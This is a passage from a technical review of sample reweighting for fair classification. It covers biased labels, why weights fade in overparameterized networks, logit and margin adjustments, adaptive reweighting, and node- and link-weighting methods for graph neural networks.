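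Ratio weights give higher accuracy than inverse-frequency weights, but lower balanced accuracy and F1. Balanced accuracy gives missed positives the same extra importance as inverse-frequency weights do. Inverse-frequency weights even beat the unweighted classifier on this measure, so a paper that reported only balanced accuracy could say that they do not reduce performance.

AUC is the same for both schemes because it depends only on the order of the scores, which does not change when the same amount is added to everyone's log-odds. It is therefore unaffected by the 70 or so additional people labelled positive under inverse-frequency weights. F1 has a different weakness, since it depends on which label the dataset codes as positive. Labelling everyone positive can give a high F1, but its balanced accuracy is always 50 percent.

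Published results for ratio weights on the Adult census income data are similar to those in the table. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) trained a logistic regression with and without the weights and varied the classification threshold. With the weights, balanced accuracy was comparable to that of the unweighted model, and the parity gap was closer to zero across the range of thresholds.

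### When the recorded labels are biased

All these calculations count a prediction as an error whenever it differs from the recorded label. If those labels are biased against a group, some of the predictions counted as errors are correct.

Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), simulated data in which every person had a true label, independent of group, and a recorded label that could be biased. They trained several classifiers on the recorded labels, including a logistic regression with ratio weights. The fairer classifiers sometimes did worse than the uncorrected one on the recorded labels, which is the usual trade-off, but they did better on the true labels, and this advantage grew with the amount of bias.

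The result depends on the assumption that the groups really have equal base rates. Wick and colleagues also used the COMPAS criminal records, where base rates differ between groups, treating recorded reoffending as the truth and adding artificial bias. When the added bias was small, the fairness methods reduced accuracy even against the "true" labels. They improved it only once the added bias was large.

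In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used a rare real dataset with two sets of labels, which records both the actual results of 856 school pupils and people's guesses of those results. They trained classifiers on the guesses and tested them on both sets. As fairness increased, accuracy fell when measured against the guesses but rose when measured against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse on the actual results. The sample is small and the ten methods tested did not include ratio weights, but the results suggest that the pattern is not just a product of simulation.

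Whether weights can repair biased data depends on how the bias arose. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes selection bias, where some people are missing from the data, from label bias, where people are present but have the wrong label. If a group's positives are missing at random, the odds of a positive label shrink by the same factor for everyone in the group. Ratio weights also multiply a group's odds by a constant, so they can exactly reverse this shrinkage if the groups' true base rates are equal and the data have the right overall share of positives.

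Label bias distorts the odds unevenly. Suppose half of a group's positives are recorded as negative. A true probability of 90 percent then appears as 45 percent, which lowers the odds by a factor of 11, and a true probability of 40 percent appears as 20 percent, which lowers them by a factor of 2.7. No single weight can correct both. The scores are still in the right order, though, and a threshold of 25 percent on the recorded probabilities would separate people at a true probability of one half. Positives need three times the weight of negatives to produce that threshold, and ratio weights would match this only by coincidence.

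Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove when reweighting recovers the best classifier, assuming unlimited data and equal true base rates. In their model, the best rule for the disadvantaged group has the same error rate everywhere. If that rate is one in three and two thirds of the group's positives are missing from the data, the people the rule labels positive go from two positives for every negative to two positives for every three negatives, and ordinary training labels the whole group negative. Giving the remaining positives a weight of 3 restores the original balance.

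Unlike ratio weights, their weights change only the disadvantaged group's odds, raising them to match those of the other group, whose data are assumed to be correct. In the 1,000-node example, this would shift the log-odds by 1.33 for group a and 0 for group b, compared with 1.12 and −0.21 under ratio weights. The difference between the groups' shifts is the same in both cases, but ratio weights also raise the threshold for group b, which is a mistake if only group a's data are biased.

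Blum and Stangl show that reweighting works if positives are either missing or mislabelled, but can fail if the data have both missing people and wrong labels. Suppose the disadvantaged group has 800 members, of whom 200 are positive. If two thirds of the negatives are missing and half of the positives are labelled negative, the data contain 100 recorded positives and 300 recorded negatives. The base rate is still 25 percent, so the reweighting formula changes nothing. But the recorded labels of the 200 true positives are split evenly, so the correct rule fits the data no better than labelling everyone negative.

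In this case, requiring both groups to have the same true positive rate during training does recover the best classifier, for example if the disadvantaged group is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule errs for fewer than one person in three. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution and any type of classifier, as long as the most accurate classifier of that type is fair and robust and the bias meets certain conditions. Requiring equal predicted-positive rates fails even in simple cases. If half of one group's positives are missing from the training data, the correct rule labels a smaller share of that group's training examples positive, so the requirement excludes that rule.

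Ratio weights have worked less well in experiments than the theory suggests. When Wick and colleagues removed positives from one group's training data, ratio weights overcompensated and left the other group at a disadvantage. Those runs also contained 20 percent label bias, so they do not isolate the effect of the removal. When Favier and colleagues tested the weights with a random forest, the weights did not fully correct even selection bias. They have no theoretical explanation, but suspect that random forests respond less to weights than other models do.

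### When the scarce group was badly fitted

Reweighting can also raise accuracy on correct labels. If a single model is too simple to learn the different patterns of two groups, the larger group dominates the fit. Giving the smaller group more weight then improves predictions for its members, but usually makes predictions somewhat worse for the majority. The smaller group's size limits the effect on overall accuracy. For example, an improvement of 5 points for a tenth of the population adds half a point.

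*Adversarial Reweighting Guided by Wasserstein Distance for Bias Mitigation* (Zhao, Fabbrizzi and colleagues, 2023) leaves the minority's weights at 1 and reduces the majority's until both groups have the same total weight. Majority members who resemble the minority keep more of their weight. Zhao and colleagues report less bias with no loss of accuracy on image and tabular data. Because the weights adapt to people's features, this is weak evidence for schemes that set weights from subgroup counts alone. With 800 people in the majority and 200 in the minority, even reducing every majority member's weight equally lowers the effective sample size from 1,000 to 640.

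### Weights, thresholds and constrained training

The main alternatives to reweighting are setting a separate threshold for each group after training, and constrained training, which adds a fairness requirement to the training problem. The best evidence on accuracy favours thresholds. Defrance and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cruz and Hardt, who found that no method applied before or during training offered a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than group thresholds on an optimal classifier.

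On US census data about public health insurance, an unconstrained model had an accuracy of 78.8 percent, but at least one group's predicted-positive rate differed from the average by half. Group thresholds reduced the largest difference to a tenth, with an accuracy of 77.5 percent. The only other method to reduce it that much, a form of constrained training called exponentiated gradient, had an accuracy of 49.6 percent. None of the four methods that alter the training data reduced the difference below three tenths. The one most similar to reweighting over- or undersamples groups.

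The ranking of the methods depends on the measure. When Defrance and colleagues scored them by AUC, group thresholds dropped to between 68 and 70 percent, against 81.2 percent for the unconstrained model, because the method is designed for yes-or-no decisions. Another form of constrained training, which penalises unfair scores directly, stayed at 81.2 percent. The best method for a bank that only needs decisions may therefore differ from the best one for a doctor who wants to see a risk score.

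Thresholds also have practical drawbacks, since they require each person's group and can be unreliable. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied a widely used threshold tool to eight prediction tasks, from bar exams to farm loans. The tool narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it originally exceeded 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it was originally below 5 points. Each of the five failures with large gaps disappeared with either a minimum group size or thresholds fitted on separate data. The tool also picks randomly between thresholds for some people, so identical runs gave different results until Narla fixed the random seed.

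Constrained training resembles reweighting. Exponentiated gradient, for example, solves a series of ordinary training problems with weighted examples. It revises the weights in response to the predictions, which gives it control over the predictions that fixed weights do not provide. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) makes a similar point about the limits of weights in boosting, which combines many simple classifiers and changes the example weights between rounds. Requiring fair weights in every round limits an average over the training examples but does not guarantee anything about the classifier's predictions.

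*Non-Discriminatory Machine Learning through Convex Fairness Criteria* (Goel, Yaghini and Faltings, 2018) trains an ordinary logistic regression, then looks for a fairer one whose training loss is higher by no more than a percentage the user sets in advance. Within that limit, it raises people's predicted chances of a positive label, giving more weight to groups that have few positives in the data.

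Goel and colleagues also show how much accuracy is lost by requiring both similar error rates and similar predicted-positive rates across groups. A common rule of thumb requires the lower predicted-positive rate to be at least 80 percent of the higher one. In the 1,000-node example, a classifier with equal error rates in both groups can meet this rule only if its true positive rate is at most 2.2 times its false positive rate. Under ratio weights, the true positive rate is about 8 times the false positive rate. Lowering the common cut-off on the bell-curve feature until the rule holds would reduce accuracy to about 70 percent. Separate thresholds for each group make the predicted-positive rates equal at 83 percent accuracy, but the error rates are then unequal.

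Direct comparisons that include ratio weights are harder to find. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested ratio weights on synthetic data generated with differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to protect individual records. Methods that alter the training data consistently reduced the gaps but also lowered predictive performance. Weaker privacy made the data more useful overall but did not much change how these methods compared with the others. Ratio weights did better than a method that edits people's features to make the groups look alike.

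## Why fixed weights can lose their effect in large networks

Group weights shift a classifier's thresholds by a known amount only if its scores match the proportions of positives and negatives in the weighted data. A large neural network can instead learn the label of every training example, and the weights may then barely change its predictions.

### How the effect fades

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the logistic loss. If a classifier's log-odds favour an example's correct label by an amount m (the margin), the loss on that example is ln(1 + e^(−m)). For large margins this is close to e^(−m), and a weight w changes it to

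w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of w therefore has the same effect as subtracting ln w from the margin. The 16-to-1 ratio between the largest and smallest inverse-frequency weights in the 1,000-node example corresponds to a difference of about 2.8 units of margin, which is large if typical margins are around 3 and very small if they are around 50.

Margins can grow without limit if the training data are linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can separate all the positives from all the negatives. Doubling every parameter of a linear classifier with such a boundary leaves the boundary in place and doubles every margin, so training can always reduce the loss further. As the margins grow, the examples nearest the boundary account for almost all of the remaining loss. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, then gradually turns the boundary toward the position farthest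 from the nearest examples on both sides.

This maximum-margin boundary depends on where the nearest examples are, not on their weights. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, note that logistic regression therefore ends up with the same boundary with or without inverse-frequency group weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a formal account for deep networks. As summarized in *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), their work shows that weights on common loss functions do not change the final model but can speed up training when the data are imbalanced.

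Suppose a classifier is trained on two examples, a positive at 1 and a negative at −1 on a single feature. Its log-odds are a slope times the feature plus a constant, and without weights its boundary is at 0. If the positive has a weight of 16, the best constant is about ½ × ln 16, or 1.4. This moves the boundary to −0.28 at a slope of 5, but only to −0.03 at a slope of 50. The weights add 1.4 to every node's log-odds at both slopes, but they change fewer predictions at the steeper one because fewer nodes have log-odds that close to the threshold.

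Training takes a very long time to get that far. In this example, plain gradient descent needs roughly 150 times as many steps to reach a slope of 10 as to reach a slope of 5. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) states that, in general, the pull toward the maximum-margin boundary appears very late in training, and that even linear models approach that boundary exponentially slowly.

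### What the experiments found

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the effect of weighting also fades in realistic networks. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 cat and 5,000 dog images, varying the class weights from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. They measured the share of test images it labelled as dogs, which is the predicted-positive rate if "dog" is the positive label.

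Early in training, the weights had a large effect on this share, but after 1,000 passes through the data there was no clear relationship. On average, 82 percent of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78 percent of models that differed only in their random starting values. The first figure is based on majority votes over nine runs, which removes some of the chance variation. Flipping 5 percent of the training labels made little difference, because the network could memorise the wrong labels too.

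When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the share of positive predictions took more than 100 passes over the training data to settle under the more extreme weights. This kind of training typically takes three or four passes, so the weights would normally still affect predictions when it ends.

Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos in which blond men make up less than 1 percent of the training images. All the networks used inverse-frequency weights for the four combinations of hair colour and gender. The smallest network had an error rate of 25.6 percent on its worst subgroup in the test images. The largest networks made no errors in training and had better average accuracy, but in new photos they failed to recognise more than 60 percent of blond men, their worst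 subgroup, as blond.

Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to how much a network has to memorise. A large network can use gender as a shortcut for hair colour and memorise the few blond men as exceptions. This may take less memorisation than learning a noisier but more reliable pattern. In their simulations, larger models did better on the worst subgroup once all subgroups were the same size.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of balancing subgroups on two image and two text datasets. One method drew training examples so that every subgroup was equally likely to appear, instead of multiplying losses by weights. With carefully chosen settings, this raised the average accuracy on the worst subgroup from 73.5 to 78.4 percent. Reducing every subgroup to the size of the smallest raised it to 78.8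 percent.

They then excluded early stopping and strong penalties on large parameters. Accuracy fell by 12 points with balanced sampling and 9.4 points with ordinary training, so balanced sampling kept less than half of its original advantage. With the reduced subgroups, it fell by only 1.5 points.

Newer theory has mostly clarified when weights matter. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) finds that reweighting brings the training objective closer to the population error, but that training long enough without weights can sometimes compensate for the imbalance by making the loss very small. *Thumb on the Scale* finds that weights do affect the result when only a network's last layer is retrained and that layer has too few parameters to fit every example. Weights therefore risk losing their effect in flexible networks that train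 for a long time, and the risk is greatest when labelled examples are scarce, as with the 100 training nodes on Bail.

### Early stopping and penalties on large parameters

Early stopping works because it ends training while many margins are still small. But how much shift remains depends on when training stops, which the weighting formulas don't specify.

In practice, people decide when to stop training by testing the network on separate validation data. This works much better if they know everyone's sensitive attribute in those data. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead of accuracy on the worst subgroup, balanced sampling lost 17.2 points of accuracy on that subgroup.

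An L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared parameters, times a constant, to the training loss. Past a certain size, larger parameters increase the penalty by more than they reduce the rest of the loss, which limits the margins. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, the penalty restored some of the effect of the weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not, probably because it does not penalise large parameters. Batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network, also restored some of the effect, but Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain why.

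They object that a weight's effect then depends on the strength of the penalty. Two teams could use the same group weights with different penalties and end up with different predicted-positive rates. Either remedy gives the full log-odds shift only if it also makes the network's scores match the real proportions in the weighted data. Otherwise, one has to measure the predictions to find out how far the thresholds have moved.

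### Removing examples instead of weighting them

Removing examples from the common subgroups can move even the maximum-margin boundary, because some of the examples nearest to it disappear. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, removing cats or dogs from the training set clearly changed the share of images labelled as dogs, and weights meant to offset the resulting imbalance failed to do so. Repeating scarce examples doesn't move the maximum-margin boundary, because exact copies are in the same place as the originals.

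Sagawa and colleagues found that a large network trained on only 3.4 percent of the CelebA images, with equal numbers from each subgroup, had a worst-subgroup error of 15.1 percent. The best weighted network, which used all the images, had a worst-subgroup error of 25.6 percent. The two networks' average errors were almost identical, at 11.1 and 11.3 percent.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues note that balanced sampling with early stopping is partly the same remedy. If the number of draws equals the number of training images in CelebA, their formula implies that the network is trained on only about 44 percent of the images without blond hair, and on the rest only if training continues.

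Removing people until all subgroups are the same size changes the overall predicted-positive rate, as inverse-frequency weights do, and would leave only 120 people in the 1,000-node example. Removing just enough people to match the proportions under ratio weights would leave 429, with a base rate of 35 percent in both groups. Group a would have 30 positive and 56 negative members, and group b would have 120 positive and 223 negative members.

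In experiments by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, removing examples by label alone lowered average worst-subgroup accuracy to 69.6 percent, from a higher level under ordinary training. This may be because it discarded many members of the smallest subgroups.

### Adjusting scores and margins

The most direct way to restore the shift is to apply it after training. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, do this for scarce classes. With two labels, their rule is

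adjusted log-odds = log-odds − τ × ln(number of positives / number of negatives)

where τ is normally 1. This is the class-only shift. Replacing the overall counts with the counts for a person's own group gives the shift from inverse-frequency weights, and adding the overall log-odds back gives the shift from ratio weights. Both group versions require the person's group at prediction time, just like separate thresholds.

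The result is exact only if the network's scores are realistic probabilities. Large networks are often overconfident. If a network's log-odds are twice as large as they should be, the shift has to be twice as large, which is why Menon and colleagues allow other values of τ. They tested the rule on images from ten classes, the most common of which had 100 times as many training examples as the rarest. The average error rate across classes fell from 27.2 to 22.6 percent with τ = 1, and to 19.1 percent with the best τ. However, the rule can't change the order of the scores within a group. If a network gives new blond men lower scores than many dark-haired men, lowering the threshold for men enough to label the blond men correctly will also label many dark-haired men as blond.

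Menon and colleagues also build the adjustment into the loss function, so that the network learns the shifted scores itself. The average error was then 22.3 percent, slightly better than with the adjustment after training at τ = 1. But Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, prove for linear models on separable data that this kind of adjustment eventually loses its effect, for the same reason as weights do. Adding an offset c to the exponent of the loss gives

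ln(1 + e^(c − m)) ≈ e^(−(m − c))

which is the same as a weight of e^c once the margins are large. Kini and colleagues show that multiplying the margin works better. An example with a multiplier of ½ needs twice the margin to reach the same loss, however long training continues.

The next table applies all three adjustments to the positive example in the two-example case and gives the boundary's position with the best constant for each slope.

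| Slope | Weight of 16 | Offset of ln 16 | Multiplier of ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.24 |
| 10 | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.29 |
| 50 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.32 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |

At the start of training, when all scores are still zero, a multiplier of ½ halves an example's influence, just as a weight of ½ would, so it harms the subgroup it is meant to help. Kini and colleagues therefore combine multipliers with offsets, which have the opposite effect early on.

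They tested a subgroup version on Waterbirds, a set of bird photos in which 1.2 percent of the training images show waterbirds on land. The multiplier for this subgroup was about 0.29, compared with 1 for the largest subgroup. After 300 passes, accuracy on the worst subgroup was 68.1 percent with no adjustment, 70.1 percent with offsets, 75.4 percent with multipliers and 76.7 percent with both. The difference in accuracy between backgrounds, averaged over the two kinds of bird, fell from 25.3 to 18.1 points with both.

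Results for scarce classes fit the theory less well. On ten-class images with the same imbalance as Menon and colleagues used, Kini and colleagues measured average accuracy across classes at 71.9 percent without weights and 72.6 percent with inverse-frequency weights. Offsets raised it to 80.8 percent and multipliers to 79.6 percent. The networks had probably not reached the stage at which offsets stop working.

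Multipliers move the boundary by a share of the distance between examples rather than by a fixed amount of log-odds, so they do not reproduce the group thresholds that weights are meant to set. They have to be tuned on data because the number of additional people they label positive depends on how the features are distributed.

### Weights that respond to predictions

Weights can also come from the classifier's current predictions instead of the recorded labels. If the first weights have too little effect, the next ones are then larger. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Fair Classifier Generalization through Adaptive Priority Reweighing*, start with an unweighted classifier and repeat the following steps. For the statistical parity gap, the method

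1. counts how many members of each group the classifier labels positive and negative;
2. updates the weight of each subgroup with the formula below;
3. divides each subgroup's total weight among its members, giving more to those with scores close to the threshold;
4. trains the classifier again with the new weights.

The formula in the second step is

new weight = old weight × [n(ŷ) × n(s) + α] / [N × n(ŷ, s) + α]

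where n(ŷ) is the number of people with predicted label ŷ, n(ŷ, s) is the number of them in group s, and α is a constant that dampens the changes. The factor for positive predictions applies to people whose recorded label is positive, and the factor for negative predictions to the others. With α = 0, it is the independence ratio with predictions in place of labels.

After the first update in the bell-curve example, the positive members of group a have a weight of about 3.0, compared with 2.33 under fixed ratio weights. The table shows what happens next if the classifier learns the weighted probabilities exactly, α is 0, and all members of a subgroup have the same weight.

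| Round | Labelled positive in a | Labelled positive in b | Gap | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11% | 38% | 27.4 points | 32.9% |
| 1 | 22% | 36% | 13.5 points | 32.9% |
| 2 | 29% | 34% | 5.7 points | 33.1% |
| 3 | 31% | 34% | 2.3 points | 33.2% |
| 4 | 33% | 33% | 0.9 points | 33.3% |

Fixed ratio weights leave a gap of 16.5 points. The adaptive rule leaves a smaller one because it measures the gap in the predictions rather than in the training labels.

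Hu and colleagues found a similar difference on the Adult census data with logistic regression.

| Method | Accuracy | Statistical parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 84.5% | 16.3 points |
| Fixed ratio weights | 83.4% | 8.0 points |
| FairBatch | 82.3% | 1.2 points |
| Label bias correction | 82.4% | 1.0 points |
| Adaptive priority reweighing | 82.3% | 0.1 points |

FairBatch adjusts how many examples from each subgroup go into each training batch. Label bias correction updates subgroup weights repeatedly, but gives all members of a subgroup the same weight. Most of the improvement over fixed weights therefore seems to come from repeated updates, not from the extra weight near the threshold. Hu and colleagues argue that this extra weight helps the result carry over to new people, and FairBatch's gap did grow from 0.4 points in training to 1.2 in testing. But differences of a point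 are hard to interpret, because chance could easily change a gap by half a point on a test set with a third of the Adult data.

The method was less effective on a large image network. Hu and colleagues used it to reduce the equalized odds gap, the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates. The gap fell from 9.1 to 0.9 points on Adult and from 28.6 to 8.0 on a text dataset, but only from 9.1 to 5.9 on the image network, which predicts gender from photos of faces, with race as the sensitive attribute.

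Memorisation may be part of the reason. For equalized odds, the update compares each group's true positive and true negative rates in training with the overall rates. If the network labels every training example correctly, all of these rates are 100 percent and the weights never change, however large the gap is among new people. For statistical parity, the predictions under the same condition match the labels, so every round multiplies the weights by the same ratios. Without damping or rescaling, a ratio weight of 2.33 would grow to about 4,700 after ten rounds.

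Predictions on separate validation data would avoid both problems, but this requires more labelled people whose group is known. Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *LiLAW*, already use validation data to adjust weights during training. Their weights depend on how confidently the network agrees or disagrees with each recorded label. The main aim is to cope with wrong labels, and the rule does not target a gap between groups, although Moturu and colleagues report improved fairness on Adult. (Some methods for graphs set weights from the gradients of the loss.)

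An adaptive rule can be set to target a particular gap by changing the expected numbers in its update. For a gap of 5 points in the 1,000-node example, group a's target would be 4 points below the overall rate and group b's would be 1 point above it, because group b is four times as large.

Closing the gap between groups doesn't determine the overall predicted-positive rate. Hu and colleagues' rule moves both groups toward the classifier's current overall rate, which is why that rate barely changes in the example, but nothing in the rule prevents it from drifting. If the classifier labels everyone positive, the gap is zero, every update factor is 1 (with α above 0), and the rule leaves the classifier unchanged. Hu and colleagues report accuracy and gaps, but not the overall rate. Replacing the current rate in the update with a fixed target, such as 35 percent, would let the same procedure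 steer both the gap and the overall rate.

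## Weighting nodes when predictions depend on neighbours

In a graph neural network, the score for a labelled node depends on its neighbours' features as well as its own. Giving a node a large weight therefore also increases its neighbours' influence on training, so equal total weight for each subgroup does not mean equal influence.

### What a node's weight multiplies

A very simple graph neural network averages the features of a node and its neighbours and feeds the result into a logistic regression. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Node Importance Assessment*, derive the gradient for networks of this kind, which determines how training changes the parameters. With two labels, each labelled node contributes

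weight × (predicted probability − label) × average features of the node and its neighbours

In an ordinary logistic regression, the last factor would be the node's own features. Subgroup weights control only the first factor.

The client from the first example has savings of 0.2, and the layer's output for this client was 0.5 with wealthy neighbours and 0.15 with poor ones. If the client has a positive label, a weight of 8.33 and a current score of 50 percent, the contribution to the savings coefficient has a size of 8.33 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.1 with wealthy neighbours and 8.33 × 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.6 with poor ones.

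In the Credit graph, people have about 96 links each, so a plain average over a person and their neighbours gives the person's own features a share of about 1 percent. Nearly all of these links connect people in the same age group. Weighting one card holder therefore mostly weights the features of other people, usually from the same age group. Links in the two Pokec graphs also run mostly within groups, at about 95 percent judging by the figures of Ye and colleagues.

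The log-odds shift formula still holds in principle, because its derivation works for any features, including those of neighbours. But it assumes the network learns the weighted probabilities accurately, which is harder when few nodes have labels.

### Few labels and many unlabelled neighbours

On Bail, only 100 of the 18,876 defendants have labels that the network can use in training. Each of the 100 has about 34 links, so a one-layer network also learns from the features of up to 3,400 other defendants, and a second layer adds the neighbours of those neighbours. Nearly all of these defendants are unlabelled and have no weight of their own. They affect training only through the weights of the labelled defendants near them, who may belong to a different subgroup, so balancing the subgroups among the 100 labelled defendants does not balance them among the neighbours.

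The position of the labelled nodes matters too. If a node from a scarce class has neighbours mostly from a common class, averaging features across them makes the node look like the common class. *Imbalanced Node Classification With Synthetic Over-Sampling* describes how this message passing amplifies the dominance of common classes. ReNode gives less weight to labelled nodes near the border between classes, but according to Song, Park and Yang (2022), in *TAM*, this earlier method works only on graphs where linked nodes tend to have the same label.

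### False positives next to weighted nodes

Suppose one member of a scarce class has a feature value of 1 and is linked to three members of a common class, who have a value of 0. Each of those three also has two other neighbours with a value of 0. Averaging each person's value with their neighbours' values gives all four people 0.25, so the network makes the same prediction for each of them. Without weights, it assigns all four to the common class and makes one mistake. If the scarce class has a weight of 4, the weighted odds are 4 to 3 in its favour, so the network assigns all four to the scarce class and makes three mistakes.

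Song and colleagues tested whether such errors cluster around particular nodes. They identified scarce-class nodes that had unusually many links to some other class, compared with the average for their own class, and counted how often the network wrongly assigned common-class nodes to a scarce class. These false positives were much more frequent next to the unusual nodes than elsewhere. This held for simple reweighting and two other balancing methods, on a graph where neighbours tend to share a label and on one where they tend to differ.

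"False positive" here means wrongly assigning a node to a scarce class. On Credit, the scarce class is the negative one, so this error would mean predicting a negative label for someone whose true label is positive.

Song and colleagues' remedy, called TAM, adjusts the network's scores during training according to each labelled node's surroundings. For a node with label y, it adds this amount to the score of another class t:

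−max(0, ln[(C(y, y) / D(y)) × (D(t) / C(y, t))])

D is the share of each label among the node and its neighbours, and C(y, ·) is the average of these shares over nodes with label y. Suppose the shares for scarce-class nodes average 75 percent scarce and 25 percent common, but one scarce-class node has the reverse. The expression in square brackets is then 3 × 3 = 9, and TAM lowers the common class's score by ln 9, or 2.2. This reduces the node's loss, so the node has less effect on training. If the correct label's score is already far above the other's, the effect is about the same as dividing the node's weight by 9.

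A second adjustment measures how far a node's surroundings differ from the average for its own class in the direction of the average for the other class. It is 0 when the surroundings are typical of the node's own class and −1 when they are typical of the other class. Two settings control the strength of the adjustments. TAM needs the labels of all neighbours, so it uses the network's current predictions for unlabelled ones. It softens these predictions for scarce classes, because networks tend to predict those classes too confidently near training nodes that belong to them.

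*GraphSHA* (2023) creates artificial scarce-class nodes that are hard to classify, and it blocks messages from the scarce class to neighbouring classes.

### Choosing nodes by their effect on a balanced sample

Chen and colleagues object that fixed class weights treat outliers like typical members of a class and do not change as the network learns. Their method, NodeImport, sets aside a small sample with equal numbers from each class. A training node is useful if learning from it would improve the network's predictions on this sample. Testing every node separately would take too long, so they derive an approximation:

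importance = learning rate × sum over the sample of (similarity of surroundings × similarity of errors)

NodeImport gives a node positive importance if the nodes in the sample with similar surroundings have errors in the same direction. At each step, the network trains only on nodes with positive importance, so each node has a weight of 0 or 1 that can change during training. NodeImport would tend to leave out a scarce-class node surrounded by the common class, because that node resembles common-class nodes in the sample, whose errors are in the opposite direction.

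The formula also works for artificial nodes, and for unlabelled nodes if the network's prediction is used as the label. NodeImport can therefore train on unlabelled people, whom subgroup weighting leaves out, although wrong predictions become wrong training labels.

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on three networks of scientific papers and two networks of Amazon products. The most common class had 50 times as many training nodes as the rarest. The table shows balanced accuracy, here the average accuracy across classes, for one standard network. Balanced Softmax adjusts scores for class size when computing the loss.

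| Method | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Amazon Photo | Amazon Computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 75.4% | 51.8% | 52.1% | 78.1% | 66.9% |
| Class weights | 81.7% | 61.0% | 81.1% | 90.5% | 87.8% |
| Balanced Softmax | 81.9% | 64.9% | 82.4% | 90.0% | 86.3% |
| Balanced Softmax with TAM | 82.4% | 64.9% | 81.5% | 86.2% | 77.8% |
| NodeImport | 83.7% | 65.1% | 84.0% | 91.8% | 90.8% |

Simple class weights bring most of the improvement. Song and colleagues found that TAM consistently improved the methods they combined it with, but here it changed results on the paper networks by about a point at most and lowered them on both Amazon networks. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added TAM to two other methods, and losses on the Amazon networks ranged from 2.0 to 8.5 points across all three combinations. TAM competes with their own method, and different settings might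 have helped TAM, but its benefit clearly depends on the graph.

These methods balance classes and ignore sensitive attributes. If positive members of a disadvantaged group have unusually many negative neighbours, TAM would reduce their influence, which could partly undo the intended effect of subgroup weights. NodeImport could use a sample with equal numbers from all four subgroups, but it would then implicitly target even odds of a positive label in both groups, as inverse-frequency weights do. On Bail, the sample would also use up some of the 100 labelled nodes.

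### Weights on links

A weight on a link changes how much one person's features contribute to another person's score. Node weights in the loss change how much errors count, without changing the network's inputs. Link weights can affect both labelled and unlabelled people, but balancing links between groups requires knowing the group of everyone in the graph. There is also no formula like the log-odds shift that relates link weights to a group's threshold.

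The case for link weights is that averaging over one's own group makes groups easier to tell apart. Suppose savings average 0.4 in one group and 0.6 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both. Guessing a person's group by whether their savings exceed 0.5 is right 69 percent of the time. If each person's value is replaced by the average of 16 people from their own group, the standard deviation falls to 0.05 and the guess is right 98 percent of the time. If the average instead covers eight people from each group, the guess is right only half the time.

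In *BeMap*, Lin, Kang and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect on Pokec-z. They trained a plain neural network and a graph neural network without users' regions, then tried to predict region from the output of each network's first layer. They could do no better than guess the larger region for everyone with the plain network, but the graph network's output let them identify many users from the smaller region, especially those whose neighbours mostly came from it too.

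Their method, BeMap, selects a new set of neighbours for each person in every round of training. If a person has neighbours from both groups, it keeps equal numbers from each, counting the person as well. If all of them belong to one group, it keeps a quarter of the neighbours, but at least four. It prefers neighbours whose own surroundings are balanced, with a selection probability proportional to

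1 / (difference between the two groups' numbers within two links + 1)

On Pokec-z, BeMap reduced the statistical parity gap of a standard graph network from 8.9 to 1.5 points and lowered its accuracy from 70.6 to 68.9 percent. When all neighbours had the same chance of selection, the gap was 5.0 points. Accuracy fell more on a graph of basketball players, where the same version of BeMap lowered it from 72.2 to 65.4 percent. The parity gap on that graph shrank by only half a point, although the equal opportunity gap fell from 13.1 to 3.8 points.

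Balancing neighbours can mean ignoring most of the graph. A card holder with 92 links within the group and four outside it would keep only seven of the 96 links. Lin and colleagues' proof that message passing amplifies bias also assumes a random graph in which every link is equally likely, so people do not favour their own group, whereas they do in the networks where the problem is worst.

FairGSE, the method of Ye and colleagues, learns a weight between 0 and 1 for every existing link. It tries to maximise a quantity called two-dimensional structural entropy:

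H = −sum over people of (d / V) × log₂(d / V(s)) − sum over groups of (g(s) / V) × log₂(V(s) / V)

Here d is the total weight of a person's links, V(s) is the sum of d over the person's group s, V is the sum of d over everyone, and g(s) is the weight of the links between group s and the other group. The first part is largest when everyone in a group has the same total link weight. The second part grows with the weight of links between groups. Ye and colleagues expect the first part to reduce false positives, because people with negative labels may otherwise receive too little information from neighbours.

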